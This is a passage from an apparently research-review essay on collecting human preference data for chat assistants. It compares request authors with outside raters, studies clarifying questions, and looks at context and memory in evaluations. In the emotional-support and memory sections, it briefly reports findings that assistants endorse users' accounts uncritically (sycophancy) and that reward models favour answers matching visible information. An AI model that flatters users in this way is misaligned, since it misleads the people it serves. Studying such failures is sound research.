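The researchers looked for such disputes in 25 of the topics and found them in 23. Authors reversed about 2% of the 5,129 judgements they had made for those 25 topics, so they aren't wrong half the time overall. Their true error rate may be higher than 2%, because they didn't recheck the undisputed ones.

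The conditions of the second look also favoured the outsiders, because the topic authors had about ten documents per topic to read instead of 207 and knew that both outsiders had disagreed with them. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The results also varied greatly, with one topic author reversing 27 of 34 judgements and another only 2 of 15.

The study also found that the outsiders' training or motivation could matter more than authorship. The researchers repeatedly split the topics into two halves and checked whether the search systems ranked in the same order on both. On one common measure of search quality, the average rank correlation (tau) was 0.49 with the professional labellers' judgements, 0.42 with the authors' and 0.27 with the students'. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, since labellers who misread a topic in the same way will apply that misreading to every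 system. But careless judging can evidently cancel the benefit of knowing what the query meant, and Sakai and colleagues recommend hiring motivated outsiders even when authors are available.

### How all these findings can be true

Outsiders can make many more mistakes than authors and still rank systems correctly, as long as their mistakes don't favour one system.

Suppose users submit 1,000 requests and prefer assistant A's answer on 600 and assistant B's on 400. If outsiders agree with the user 75% of the time, whichever assistant the user preferred, they choose A on 450 of the first 600 requests and on 100 of the other 400, or 550 in total. They disagree with users on 250 requests but still put A first. A's lead is half as large, though, so a developer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it. This matches the findings in search, where different judges usually produced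 similar rankings but larger samples were often needed when outsiders did the judging.

Now suppose A's answers are technical, B's are plain, and outsiders tend to picture beginners. Outsiders agree with 95% of the authors who preferred B but only 65% of those who preferred A. They choose A on 390 of the 600 requests whose authors preferred A and on 20 of the other 400, or 410 in total, so B wins. Yet they agree with authors on 77% of requests, slightly more than before. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't guarantee the right winner. A developer also needs to know whether the disagreements favour one assistant.

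A bias shared among raters could explain why Google's outside raters disliked a change that seemed neutral to the people who wrote the requests and to users of the live search engine. It could also explain why some systems' results changed much more than others' when Parry and colleagues brought in new judges, although they didn't establish the cause.

The reversals that Sakai and colleagues found fit this explanation too. A tired author who overlooks a good page still knows what she was looking for, and a second reader can catch the mistake. An outsider who doesn't know the purpose of a search can't discover it by reading more carefully.

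Stable rankings are less reassuring for a developer who wants to train an assistant, because a ranking averages mistakes over many requests, while a reward model learns from individual comparisons. If 60% of request authors prefer one answer to another and outsiders' random mistakes reduce that to 55%, the gap between the answers' Bradley–Terry scores falls from 0.41 to 0.20, and the reward model favours the right answer only half as strongly. If outsiders' mistakes push that share below 50%, the reward model learns to favour the wrong answer.

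### From search results to chat answers

Request authors may have a larger advantage over outside raters in chat than in search. A list of ten links can include pages for several kinds of reader, but a single explanation of Schrödinger's cat can have only one length and one level of difficulty. Many of the disagreements between raters that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were about these choices.

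Authors of chat requests can also judge answers immediately. Google's experiments started after 19 weeks of query collection, so some authors judged results four months or more after contributing the query and may have forgotten what they had wanted.

Personalisation could widen the gap further. Chouldechova and Mease showed everyone in their experiments results that ignored the query author's location and history. They predicted that outsiders' judgements might become "completely useless for many experiments" once search engines adapted results to the user. Outsiders face the same difficulty with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, because they haven't seen those conversations.

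The advantage could also be smaller in chat than in search, because people often explain more in a chat request, which gives outsiders more to work with. But extra words don't always remove the advantage, since the dropped-word experiment used only queries of five or more words and produced the largest saving. Paid chat workers also often invent requests, whereas Google's raters supplied searches they had made for their own reasons.

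Evidence from another field suggests that outsiders have trouble telling what a writer has in mind. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people in the United States to share 729 of their social media posts and mark the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then tried to identify the emotions in each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these traits. Five language models did the same task.

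| Who read the posts | Share of the emotions they chose that the writer had also chosen | Share of the writer's emotions that they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the writer | 38% | 29% | 0.32 |
| People different from the writer | 36% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and all the figures are averages across the emotions. The readers' answers are majority votes within each group, so these errors remained even after several people's guesses were combined.

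People who resembled the writer did significantly better than people who didn't, but F1 rose by only 0.04. If the same holds for chat, hiring raters who resemble an assistant's users would help a little, but those raters wouldn't replace the users. The language models did better than either group because they found more of the writers' emotions, and they were about as likely as people to name an emotion the writer hadn't chosen.

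Readers had to pick from 28 labels, some of them very similar, which is harder than choosing between two answers. The researchers also treated each writer's choices as correct, although a writer might have chosen differently a week later. So the study shows that writers and readers often disagree about what a post expresses, but not how often outsiders would misjudge which of two chat answers a person needs.

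No published experiment seems to have done for chat what Chouldechova and Mease did for search. That would require the people who wrote the requests and outsiders to judge the same answers, with an independent way of knowing which answer was better. Agreement rates alone, such as the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and Bai and colleagues' workers, can't show whether people judge answers to their own requests better than outsiders do.

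### Better at what?

The person who wrote a request is the best judge of some qualities in an answer and a poor judge of others. Coyne distinguishes between raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence and raters who exercise authority, which helps to separate these two groups of qualities.

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, a trained outsider should do better than the person who wrote the request. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to assume the user is an intelligent adult without specialist knowledge. A physics student who judges answers to her own request will choose the technical explanation, and the designers will count that as a mistake. If raters are checked against the designers' labels, the check will also screen out people who accurately reported their own needs.

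If raters are there to provide evidence, the best judge depends on what we want to find out. The student is the best judge of what she meant, and a physicist is the best judge of whether the answer is true.

Authority is the hardest role for the author of a request to claim on her own. Coyne argues that being a rater doesn't by itself give one person authority, but that a group may acquire it if it represents the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. The student seems entitled to decide how much physics goes into her own explanation, but her vote also trains an assistant for other people, who haven't agreed to let her decide for them.

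Applying these distinctions to the author of a request gives a different judge for each question:

| Question about an answer | Best-placed judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant understand the request? | The author | She knows what she meant |
| Are the length and difficulty right for her? | The author | She can tell whether she followed it and whether it was enough |
| Is it true? | Somebody with knowledge of the subject | The author may have asked because she didn't know |
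| Does it follow the company's guidelines? | A trained outsider | The author is judging for herself |
| Could it cause harm? | Experts, together with people exposed to the harm | Each group may notice dangers that the other misses |
| Should the assistant take a side in a political controversy? | A representative panel | The decision affects everyone who uses the assistant |

Style is the most debatable case. Coyne assigns it mainly to the designers because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. On this view, if the person who wrote the request prefers short answers, that is useful market research, but the company doesn't have to follow it. But a user who can't understand an answer is harmed by the company's choice, and she may have no easy way to tell the company why the answer failed. OpenAI moved towards the user's side when it removed most of its detailed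 style guidance.

Coyne recommends that developers collect judgements on each quality separately, with different raters and instructions. The student could then judge difficulty while a physicist checks the facts. But the developer must still decide how much each judgement counts when they conflict, as when the student loves an explanation that the physicist considers misleading. Coyne acknowledges this problem but doesn't resolve it, noting that any reward model that combines several qualities in one score already weights them implicitly.

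### Harms that feel helpful

Emotional support is a difficult case because a harmful answer may be pleasant to read. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model replied to each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

Two language models then scored the replies on three behaviours. Soothing replies comforted the writer, reframing replies offered another way to look at the situation, and endorsing replies agreed with the writer's account of who or what was to blame. For example, a reply to a woman furious with her sister could say that her anger is understandable (soothing) or that her sister was being selfish (endorsing). Both the friend and the therapist soothed more than the ordinary assistant, but the friend endorsed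 more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite.

The researchers asked 94 American adults to rate 90 of these replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the raters gave the friend an average of 2.87 for helpfulness, the therapist 2.78 and the ordinary assistant 2.73, but the differences were not statistically significant. The raters also looked for specific behaviours using a simplified version of the same checklist. Two annotators with clinical training agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the ordinary raters spotted only 18 of them (60%). These raters were looking for endorsement, so raters asked only which reply is better would probably miss it more often.

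The 60% figure comes from only 30 instances, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = 0.40). Endorsement isn't always harmful, since someone who has been treated unfairly may deserve to be told so. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether any reply left people better or worse off.

They also did not ask the people who wrote the posts. Those people would know details that outsiders don't, such as whether the sister really had been selfish. But they already believe their own account, so they may be even less likely than outsiders to notice that the assistant accepted it without question. Kirk and colleagues found sycophancy in models trained on PRISM participants' own ratings, which gives some reason for concern.

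However, outsiders can miss harms that a request's author would catch. A person with high blood pressure may notice that an answer about coffee lacks a warning she needs, while a healthy rater sees nothing wrong. Coyne similarly argues that groups of people in a particular situation are often better able to anticipate how a decision will harm them. Developers therefore need both the author's knowledge of her circumstances and an expert's knowledge of the risks.

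### What would settle the matter

An experiment on chat could use most of Google's design. Volunteers would use an assistant for their own work and occasionally see two answers to a request and immediately choose one. Several outsiders would then judge the same pair without knowing who wrote the request.

The experiment would need a standard other than the author's opinion, because otherwise authors would win by definition. The researchers could create pairs in which they know which answer is better:

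- In some pairs, one answer would respond to the full request and the other to a version with a detail removed, as in the dropped-word experiment. These would test whether authors are better at noticing when an assistant has misunderstood them.
- In other pairs, the researchers would insert a factual error into one answer. These would test whether authors are worse at catching mistakes.
- For requests with a measurable result, the researchers could check what happened later, such as whether the code ran or whether the physics student could answer questions about the Copenhagen interpretation.

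Some people who wrote requests should judge the same pair of answers again a week later. If they reverse 20% of their own choices, researchers shouldn't expect outsiders to match those choices much more than 80% of the time.

If people chose the better answer to their own requests 70% of the time and outsiders chose it 65% of the time, an experiment would need roughly 1,400 judgements from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need that many for each kind of answer pair, because people might be better than outsiders at spotting misunderstandings of their own requests but worse at spotting errors, and combining the pairs could hide both differences.

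A developer could also test whether the difference affects the trained assistant. It could train one assistant on authors' choices and another on outsiders' choices about the same answers. New users would then compare the two on their own requests, while experts checked the replies for errors and harms. If the new users had no preference and the experts found no difference, reaching the authors wouldn't be worth the extra trouble.

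## Do people want a question back or an answer at once?

Clarifying questions are useful only if people are willing to answer them. People seem to welcome specific questions about things that matter to them, such as their health, but needless questions annoy them. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few studies have had the same people choose between a question and an answer.

### Health questions and everyday decisions

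*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which people used Google's experimental assistants to look into their own health questions. In one, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two assistants. One answered immediately and then asked questions, and the other asked questions for several turns before it answered. Eight people preferred the assistant that asked first. With so few people, the true share could be from 49% to 94%. The participants had set aside an hour to talk to a researcher, so they may have been more patient than somebody typing on a phone.

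In the largest study, 130 people tried ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the version that asked questions for its helpfulness, its understanding of their goals and how well it tailored its replies to them. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or future use on another topic.

This version showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another, so nobody had to wait for an answer. The result therefore supports asking questions alongside an answer, not instead of one. The two assistants also had different layouts, which may have contributed to the preference.

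People welcomed questions more for some topics than others. Those who wanted to know the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the assistant that asked questions (5.0 turns, against 3.3). For other health topics, conversation length didn't differ significantly. In a smaller study, participants who preferred ordinary Gemini generally said that it gave comprehensive answers and that their needs didn't require narrowing down.

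In that smaller study, only one participant in ten directly answered the assistant's clarifying questions. The questions appeared at different places in long replies, and some people didn't notice them. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". A developer who saw only the low reply rate might wrongly conclude that people dislike questions.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half received a plan immediately. The other half first answered two questions, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, and then received a plan based on their answers. Only 17% of this group agreed that the questions took extra effort.

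The researchers had also planted a mistake in two of every three plans, so that the plan broke one of the task's stated requirements.

| Result | Answer at once | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

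People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they also checked the plans less carefully. They accepted more plans, both correct and flawed, and were about as good as the other group at telling them apart. At these rates, if 10 of every 100 plans were flawed, they would reject about 14 fewer correct plans than the other group and accept one more flawed plan. That might be acceptable when choosing earbuds but not when getting medical advice.

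People were especially likely to miss mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of plans with such a mistake, compared with 43% of plans with a mistake elsewhere. For example, someone who chose to install the lock herself might get a plan that followed her choice but scheduled the lock to arrive in two weeks, although the task required installation within one.

Answering a clarifying question may make raters less likely to notice errors, which is a problem for two-turn labels. Satisfaction scores collected after a whole conversation may therefore exaggerate the value of asking.

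### Good and bad questions in web search

The studies by Sayres and Zheng mostly tested carefully chosen questions. Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) also tested worse ones, in web search. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, they found that good questions improved searchers' performance and satisfaction, but that poor and middling ones did enough harm that asking nothing might be better.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues followed 89 people through whole search sessions. In one task, participants looked up the city of Bellevue, Washington. Some saw only search results, and others also saw a clarifying question with clickable answers above the results. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant, a mediocre one asked whether they meant Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

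People clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones. Sessions with two poor questions in a row had an average satisfaction score of 2.97 out of 5. Sessions with two good questions in a row scored 3.33, the same as sessions without questions. These differences are small compared with the variation between individual ratings.

Participants who saw good questions bookmarked more pages as relevant (6.2, versus 3.6 with no questions) but took nearly twice as long (123 seconds, versus 67). Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, people may have found the extra pages worth about as much as the extra time.

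*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined more than 74.6 million occasions on which Bing displayed a clarifying question. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that more specific questions are more likely to engage users, and that searchers can skip a question and go to the results. A chat user who receives only a question has no results to go to, so a poor question is probably worse in chat than in search.

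### What happens when assistants don't ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed real conversations between people and chatbots built on OpenAI's models. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn and checked a sample of its labels against their own. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users sought or offered it in 6% of theirs.

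The researchers also examined conversations in which a person played the assistant. These human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns too, which makes the chatbots' rate less damning. Users still corrected or rephrased something less often with human assistants, in about 7% of their turns compared with 23% with chatbots. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, though, so the assistants may not be responsible for the whole gap.

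The chatbots also gave people more than they had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply may include what the user wanted, but the user has to find it.

In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, a user's turn had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation and a 30% chance right after another such turn. This doesn't show that an early question would have prevented the later misunderstandings, because a vague request or a difficult task could have caused both the earlier and later ones. Most conversations also started without a visible problem, so asking everyone a question would delay far more people than it helped. But the logs don't identify users who left without complaining or never noticed that an answer was wrong for them.

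Shaikh and colleagues used these conversations to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests. They trained a model to predict what each user would do next. If the model predicted a misunderstanding, the assistant should ask a clarifying question. If it predicted that the user would build on the reply, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. For the remaining requests, the assistant should just answer.

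The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed only an answer, but only about 2% of the rest. These models are now old, but their low rate of asking fits the newer results in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

RIFTS is weaker evidence about what users want, because its labels come from predictions about users' behaviour rather than from users who said they would have welcomed a question. For example, one request is for a prediction about a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. The right response according to RIFTS is a clarifying question, although the assistant's real problem is probably that it lacks up-to-date information about the teams.

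### How evaluations score clarifying questions

Developers often use LLM judges to compare assistants, and these judges may give lower scores to replies that ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues took underspecified requests from CocoNot, a collection of requests that assistants shouldn't simply carry out. GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that covered several possible answers and those that asked for clarification. An LLM judge then scored each reply separately out of 10, and the clarifying replies averaged about 1.5 points lower than the others.

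The researchers also looked at WildBench, where an LLM judge compares replies to real requests. In six of the underspecified cases, one model asked the user for clarification, and its reply lost in five. With so few cases, the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Neither test included human judgements of the same replies, so the tests show that judges favour one way of handling an unclear request, but not that they are wrong to do so.

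Zhang and colleagues propose removing contested requests from such benchmarks. They use their categorical reward model to estimate how contested each reply is, then average the estimates for each request over replies from the five highest-ranked models. People then inspect the requests with the highest averages and decide which to drop.

Removing contested comparisons would stop benchmarks from penalizing assistants for asking questions. But it would also remove the underspecified requests for which a good question is most useful, so benchmarks could no longer reward asking one. The reward model is only moderately good at finding contested comparisons, so many would remain. A benchmark could instead keep the underspecified requests, report their results separately, and have a simulated user answer the assistant's question before the judge scores the result.

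An LLM judge can also be too generous to questions. One of the judges in *SpeakRL* gives 1 to a high-quality clarifying question and 0 to any reply without one. The researchers also reward good timing, but on this measure alone, an assistant that correctly answers a clear request scores 0. How a judge treats questions evidently depends on its instructions.

Some tests of coding agents give credit for asking clarifying questions. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming tasks unclear by leaving out information, removing constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones. It then scores agents on clarification as well as on working code. Its instructions tell agents to ask if a task is unclear, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would ask without being told to.

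A user study in *Curiosity by Design* (2025) compared two sets of clarifying questions from coding assistants. Participants favoured the specially trained assistant's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases. They were choosing between questions, so the result doesn't show whether programmers would rather get the code straight away.

Health evaluations have a similar gap. Sayres and colleagues note that most of them use exam questions or judge a single reply, though some newer ones simulate a conversation or, like OpenAI's HealthBench, have clinicians review one turn of a conversation. A test that supplies all the relevant facts in advance can overestimate how much a model will help people, who may not know which facts to mention. In one experiment that Sayres and colleagues cite, models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full description, but accuracy fell by more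 than half when members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models.

### When a question is worth the wait

Asking a clarifying question is more worthwhile for longer tasks. Suppose that answering the question takes 20 seconds and always prevents a wrong guess. If a wrong guess wastes 30 seconds of reading, asking saves time only when the assistant would guess wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If it wastes 20 minutes on a research report, that threshold falls to about 1.7%. The times are invented, but realistic changes to them wouldn't alter the conclusion.

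Some products already ask clarifying questions before longer tasks. Zheng and colleagues cite the documentation for OpenAI's research report tool, deep research, and for Anthropic's software for building agents. Offering this feature suggests the companies find it useful, but it doesn't show how users react.

*SWE-Clar* gives coding agents sensible instructions for asking questions. The agent should inspect the client's files first, prefer to ask about one decision at a time, and avoid opening with a general questionnaire. It shouldn't ask again about facts it has already established. These rules would prevent many of the needless questions that annoyed web searchers.

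A wrong guess can do more than waste time. When a user asks about recording a phone call, it is worth asking which country they are in, even though the task is short, because the law varies by country.

The user must also be able to answer the question. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looked for products by answering a system's questions. They answered 11–21 questions on average, and 66–84% found the system helpful. But 12–17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, and some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

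People can often answer a specific question about something they wouldn't have thought to mention. All ten participants in the study of unexplained symptoms answered at least some of the questions from the assistant that asked first. Answering may be harder in software work, because a client may not know the technical detail the agent needs.

Users sometimes decline to answer a clarifying question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their REVOIR system with simulated users who dismissed one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still outperformed other methods with both models they tried. The researchers call these users inattentive, but a real person who replies this way may want an answer at once. An assistant should treat the reply as a reason to stop asking.

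### Do raters undervalue questions?

Supporters of clarifying questions often argue that raters reject them only because raters see a single turn. If so, the same raters should choose the question more often after seeing the conversation it leads to. If raters instead reject questions because users don't want them, seeing the rest of the conversation should make little difference.

No study described here compares the same people's choices at both points. There is also little direct evidence that human raters dislike good questions. The clearest evidence of a bias concerns LLM judges, and assistants could have other reasons for answering at once. Shaikh and colleagues note that models tend to follow instructions even before developers train them to, probably because the text they learn from contains many examples. Models might therefore ask few questions even if raters judged those questions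 fairly.

The single-turn explanation seems more plausible for consequential requests and long tasks. Sayres and colleagues' participants judged whole conversations about their own health, and most of the small group who had to wait for an answer preferred to be asked first. The preference explanation seems more plausible for poorly chosen questions. Searchers didn't favor these in either study of web search, even though they could see where the questions led. The evidence for quick searches is mixed, since good questions raised satisfaction in one of those studies but not in the other.

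An experiment could separate the two explanations. People would bring their own requests, see a direct answer and a clarifying question, and choose between them. They would then continue both conversations, in random order, and choose again. If 20% switched from the answer to the question and 5% switched the other way, the researchers would need about 85 participants for each kind of task, from quick facts to long reports, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

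The experiment should also include some needless questions. If people switched towards those too, they might like the extra conversation even when it doesn't improve the answer.

The researchers would need to plant errors in some of the final answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, and count how many the participants missed. Otherwise, a question that led people to accept a bad answer would look like a success. They could then let participants keep using the assistant for a month, with a setting to turn questions off, and record who used the setting and for which tasks.

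## What changes when raters are told who is asking

A developer can give raters the facts missing from a request without waiting for the assistant to ask about them. Malaviya and colleagues tested this on requests that needed context. For each request, GPT-4o had chosen answers to a list of follow-up questions. For example, someone who asks for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland might have a mid-range budget and be travelling with family.

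The researchers compared three pairs of 2024 models that were neighbours in Chatbot Arena's ranking at the time: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large. Each pair answered the requests under three conditions:

| Condition | What the models saw | What the raters saw |
|---|---|---|
| No context | The request | The request and both answers |
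| Context for raters only | The request | The request, the context and both answers |
| Context for everyone | The request and the context | The request, the context and both answers |

For every pair and condition, three people judged the answers to each of 100 requests, for 2,700 ratings in total. They chose an answer or declared a tie, and explained why. Five LLM judges did the same for each pair, apparently on all 1,881 requests, and no model judged its own answers.

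The models saw no context in the first two conditions, so those conditions differ only in what the raters were told. In the last two, raters have the same information but judge different answers, so comparing them measures how well each model uses context. Comparing the first and third conditions mixes the two effects.

The raters' task also changed, since people who saw the context checked both answers against its list of details before choosing a winner. The LLM judges were instructed to pick the answer that satisfied more of those details. Any rise in agreement could therefore come from the checklist rather than a better understanding of the user.

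### Agreement among raters

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of ratings that match the most common rating for the same request. With three raters, a request scores 67% if two agree and 33% if all three differ.

| Pair | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| | LLM judges | 68% | 78% | 75% |
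| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| | LLM judges | 64% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71% | 74% | 74% |
| | LLM judges | 73% | 81% | 76% |

Agreement among people rose by 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of the six increases was statistically significant. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and all six increases were significant. This difference is partly due to sample size. If the LLM judges covered the full set, they rated about 19 times as many requests as people did, so even a small change would be significant. By a rough calculation, the researchers would have needed about 300 requests per pair, not 100, to reliably detect a true rise of 5 points among people.

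All six changes among people were increases, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The published percentages imply that the three raters were unanimous on about 77 of the 300 comparisons without context, 93 when only the raters had context and 107 when everyone had it. The number of comparisons on which all three gave different verdicts fell from about 53 to 32. Raters still disagreed on nearly two-thirds of comparisons when everyone had context. The starting level was also low, since people choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would score 63% on this measure.

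The modest gain is surprising because the researchers had selected requests that seemed to need context. It may be modest because the models in the second condition still didn't know the context. If a user wants a vegan pumpkin pie and both recipes use eggs, telling raters about the diet won't help them choose. Other disagreements may have come from taste, and more information about the user wouldn't resolve them.

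Malaviya and colleagues also report a much larger rise, of 9 to 15 points, for comparisons in which one answer satisfied more of the listed details than the other. The table labels the ratings as human, but its no-context figures (68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%) exactly match those of the LLM judges in the main results, where the human figures were 70.67%, 65.99% and 71.33%. If the other rows do come from people, the corrected rise is 11 to 13 points.

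The comparison is still unfair after the correction because the no-context figures cover all the requests, while the others cover only those where the checklist favoured one answer. Raters may agree more often on these pairs of answers whether or not they know the context. The researchers could fix this for the condition in which only raters had context by recalculating the no-context figure on the same requests, because the answers came from the same set-up.

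### Which model won

Malaviya and colleagues also conclude that context can reverse the ranking of two models. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model's share first. Ties make up the rest.

| Pair | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
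| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Giving context only to the human raters didn't reverse the order of any pair of models. Two pairs reversed when the models also saw the context, with GPT-4o overtaking Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma overtaking Jamba. They reversed because the models wrote new answers and one model in each pair made better use of the context. A test without context can't measure that difference, but the reversals don't show that raters without context had misjudged the original answers.

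The margins among human raters are also thin. Gemini's lead of 49% to 40% is about 40 requests to 33, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's later lead of 53% to 33% is about 48 requests to 30, which is barely statistically significant.

LLM judges, unlike people, reversed the order of all three pairs when only the judges were given context, although Claude and Llama had been nearly tied before. The judges may have noticed mismatches that people overlooked, but the instruction to count satisfied details could also have changed what they were judging. The second explanation seems to me more likely to matter in practice, because people who saw the same kind of answers and the same context barely changed their votes.

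The LLM judges also declared fewer ties, down from 6–8% of requests to under 1%. People declared more ties for Claude and Llama, up from 4% to 18%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see no clear winner when both answers suit the user well enough, while LLM judges check each detail and choose based on small differences.

### The reasons raters gave

Context also changed how raters explained their choices. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into surface-level reasons (clarity, conciseness, formatting, tone or length) and content-level reasons (relevance, correctness, completeness, detail or fit with the context). When raters had context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

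Part of this shift comes from how the reasons are categorized. "Fit with the context" counts as content, and only raters who saw a context could give that reason. Suppose a rater prefers the shorter explanation of Schrödinger's cat for its length, with or without context. Without context, she might write that it is concise, which counts as surface-level. If the context states that the user wants two sentences, she might write that the answer matches the request, which counts as content-level.

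The second label is still more useful to a developer, because it records a user's need instead of the rater's taste. But the shift doesn't show that raters paid more attention to whether the answers were true.

### Whom default answers suit

If an assistant gets no context, its answer will suit some users better than others. To find out which, Malaviya and colleagues listed 12 attributes, including expertise, age, income and culture, and collected up to 1,000 requests per attribute for which that attribute mattered. GPT-4o answered these requests without context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to each kind of user. For expertise, it gave separate ratings for a complete beginner, an expert and three levels between them.

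GPT-4o's answers suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit people in Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

These ratings came from a single LLM judge, so the researchers checked them by having people rate answers to 25 requests for each of three attributes. The correlation between the human and LLM ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order. The finding about income is therefore the least well supported. The researchers want stronger correlations before drawing firm conclusions.

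The human check left out expertise, which matters most for requests like the one about the cat. Most of the study's human raters lived in the United States or Britain, and may have had little idea whether an answer would suit a pensioner in Peru.

The finding on expertise is reassuring for developers who write a default user into their guidelines, because a rule telling raters to assume an intelligent adult without specialist knowledge would mostly match what GPT-4o already did. But the rule doesn't cover money or culture, so raters would make their own assumptions about those. Two raters could both follow it and still disagree about whether the Swiss itinerary should include luxury hotels. If most raters are well-off Westerners, the assistant may learn to plan for users like them.

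The developer could tell raters to prefer an itinerary that states its budget or includes cheaper options. It should also ask people on low incomes whether the answers work for them, because the LLM judge's ratings differed most from people's on this point.

Telling the assistant about the user may not remove these gaps. In a further test, GPT-4o was given the user's attribute before it answered, and the same judge rated how well each answer fitted the user. The gap between the best-served and worst-served users was especially large for preferred length, level of detail, gender and age. GPT-4o often gave too much or too little detail even when the user had specified how much they wanted.

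### How real users respond to answers that use their context

The users in Malaviya and colleagues' contexts were invented, so nobody could confirm that the winning answers would have pleased them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with real users. 87 people used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of their recent requests, and added recent events from their lives.

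For each request, one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two answers, one using nine stored facts, or memories, about the person and the other using only the request. The person chose the answer they would rather receive. After removing careless work, the researchers had 821 judgements.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
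|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

Giving the models more information about the user didn't reliably produce answers the user preferred, and pushing the models to use that information made the results worse. The results also varied by model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's and GPT's answers with memories more often than without, but preferred Gemini's without memories by 60% to 31%.

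In two of the study's examples, memories about the user helped with a request that left something out, but not with one that already made sense without them. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The answer without memories had to ask what "them" meant, while the answer with memories used a note about a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night. The person slightly preferred the answer with memories. Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memories scheduled the work for noon, when the person was usually most productive, but the person much preferred the generic plan.

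For each person, the researchers chose the 15 comparisons in which memories had changed the answer most, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The memories also came from an automatic search that often returned irrelevant ones, such as a dinner with friends of the user's parents for the film request.

LLM judges favored answers that used memories more than users did. On 291 comparisons in which users had a strong preference, users chose the answer that used memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, which saw the same memories, chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork, an existing reward model, chose it 81% of the time. When Skywork couldn't see the memories, its figure fell to 20%. Skywork seems to have rewarded any answer that matched the information it saw, whether or not the user wanted that information used. The LLM judges in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment may have done something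 similar, especially since their instructions told them to.

### How steady users' own choices are

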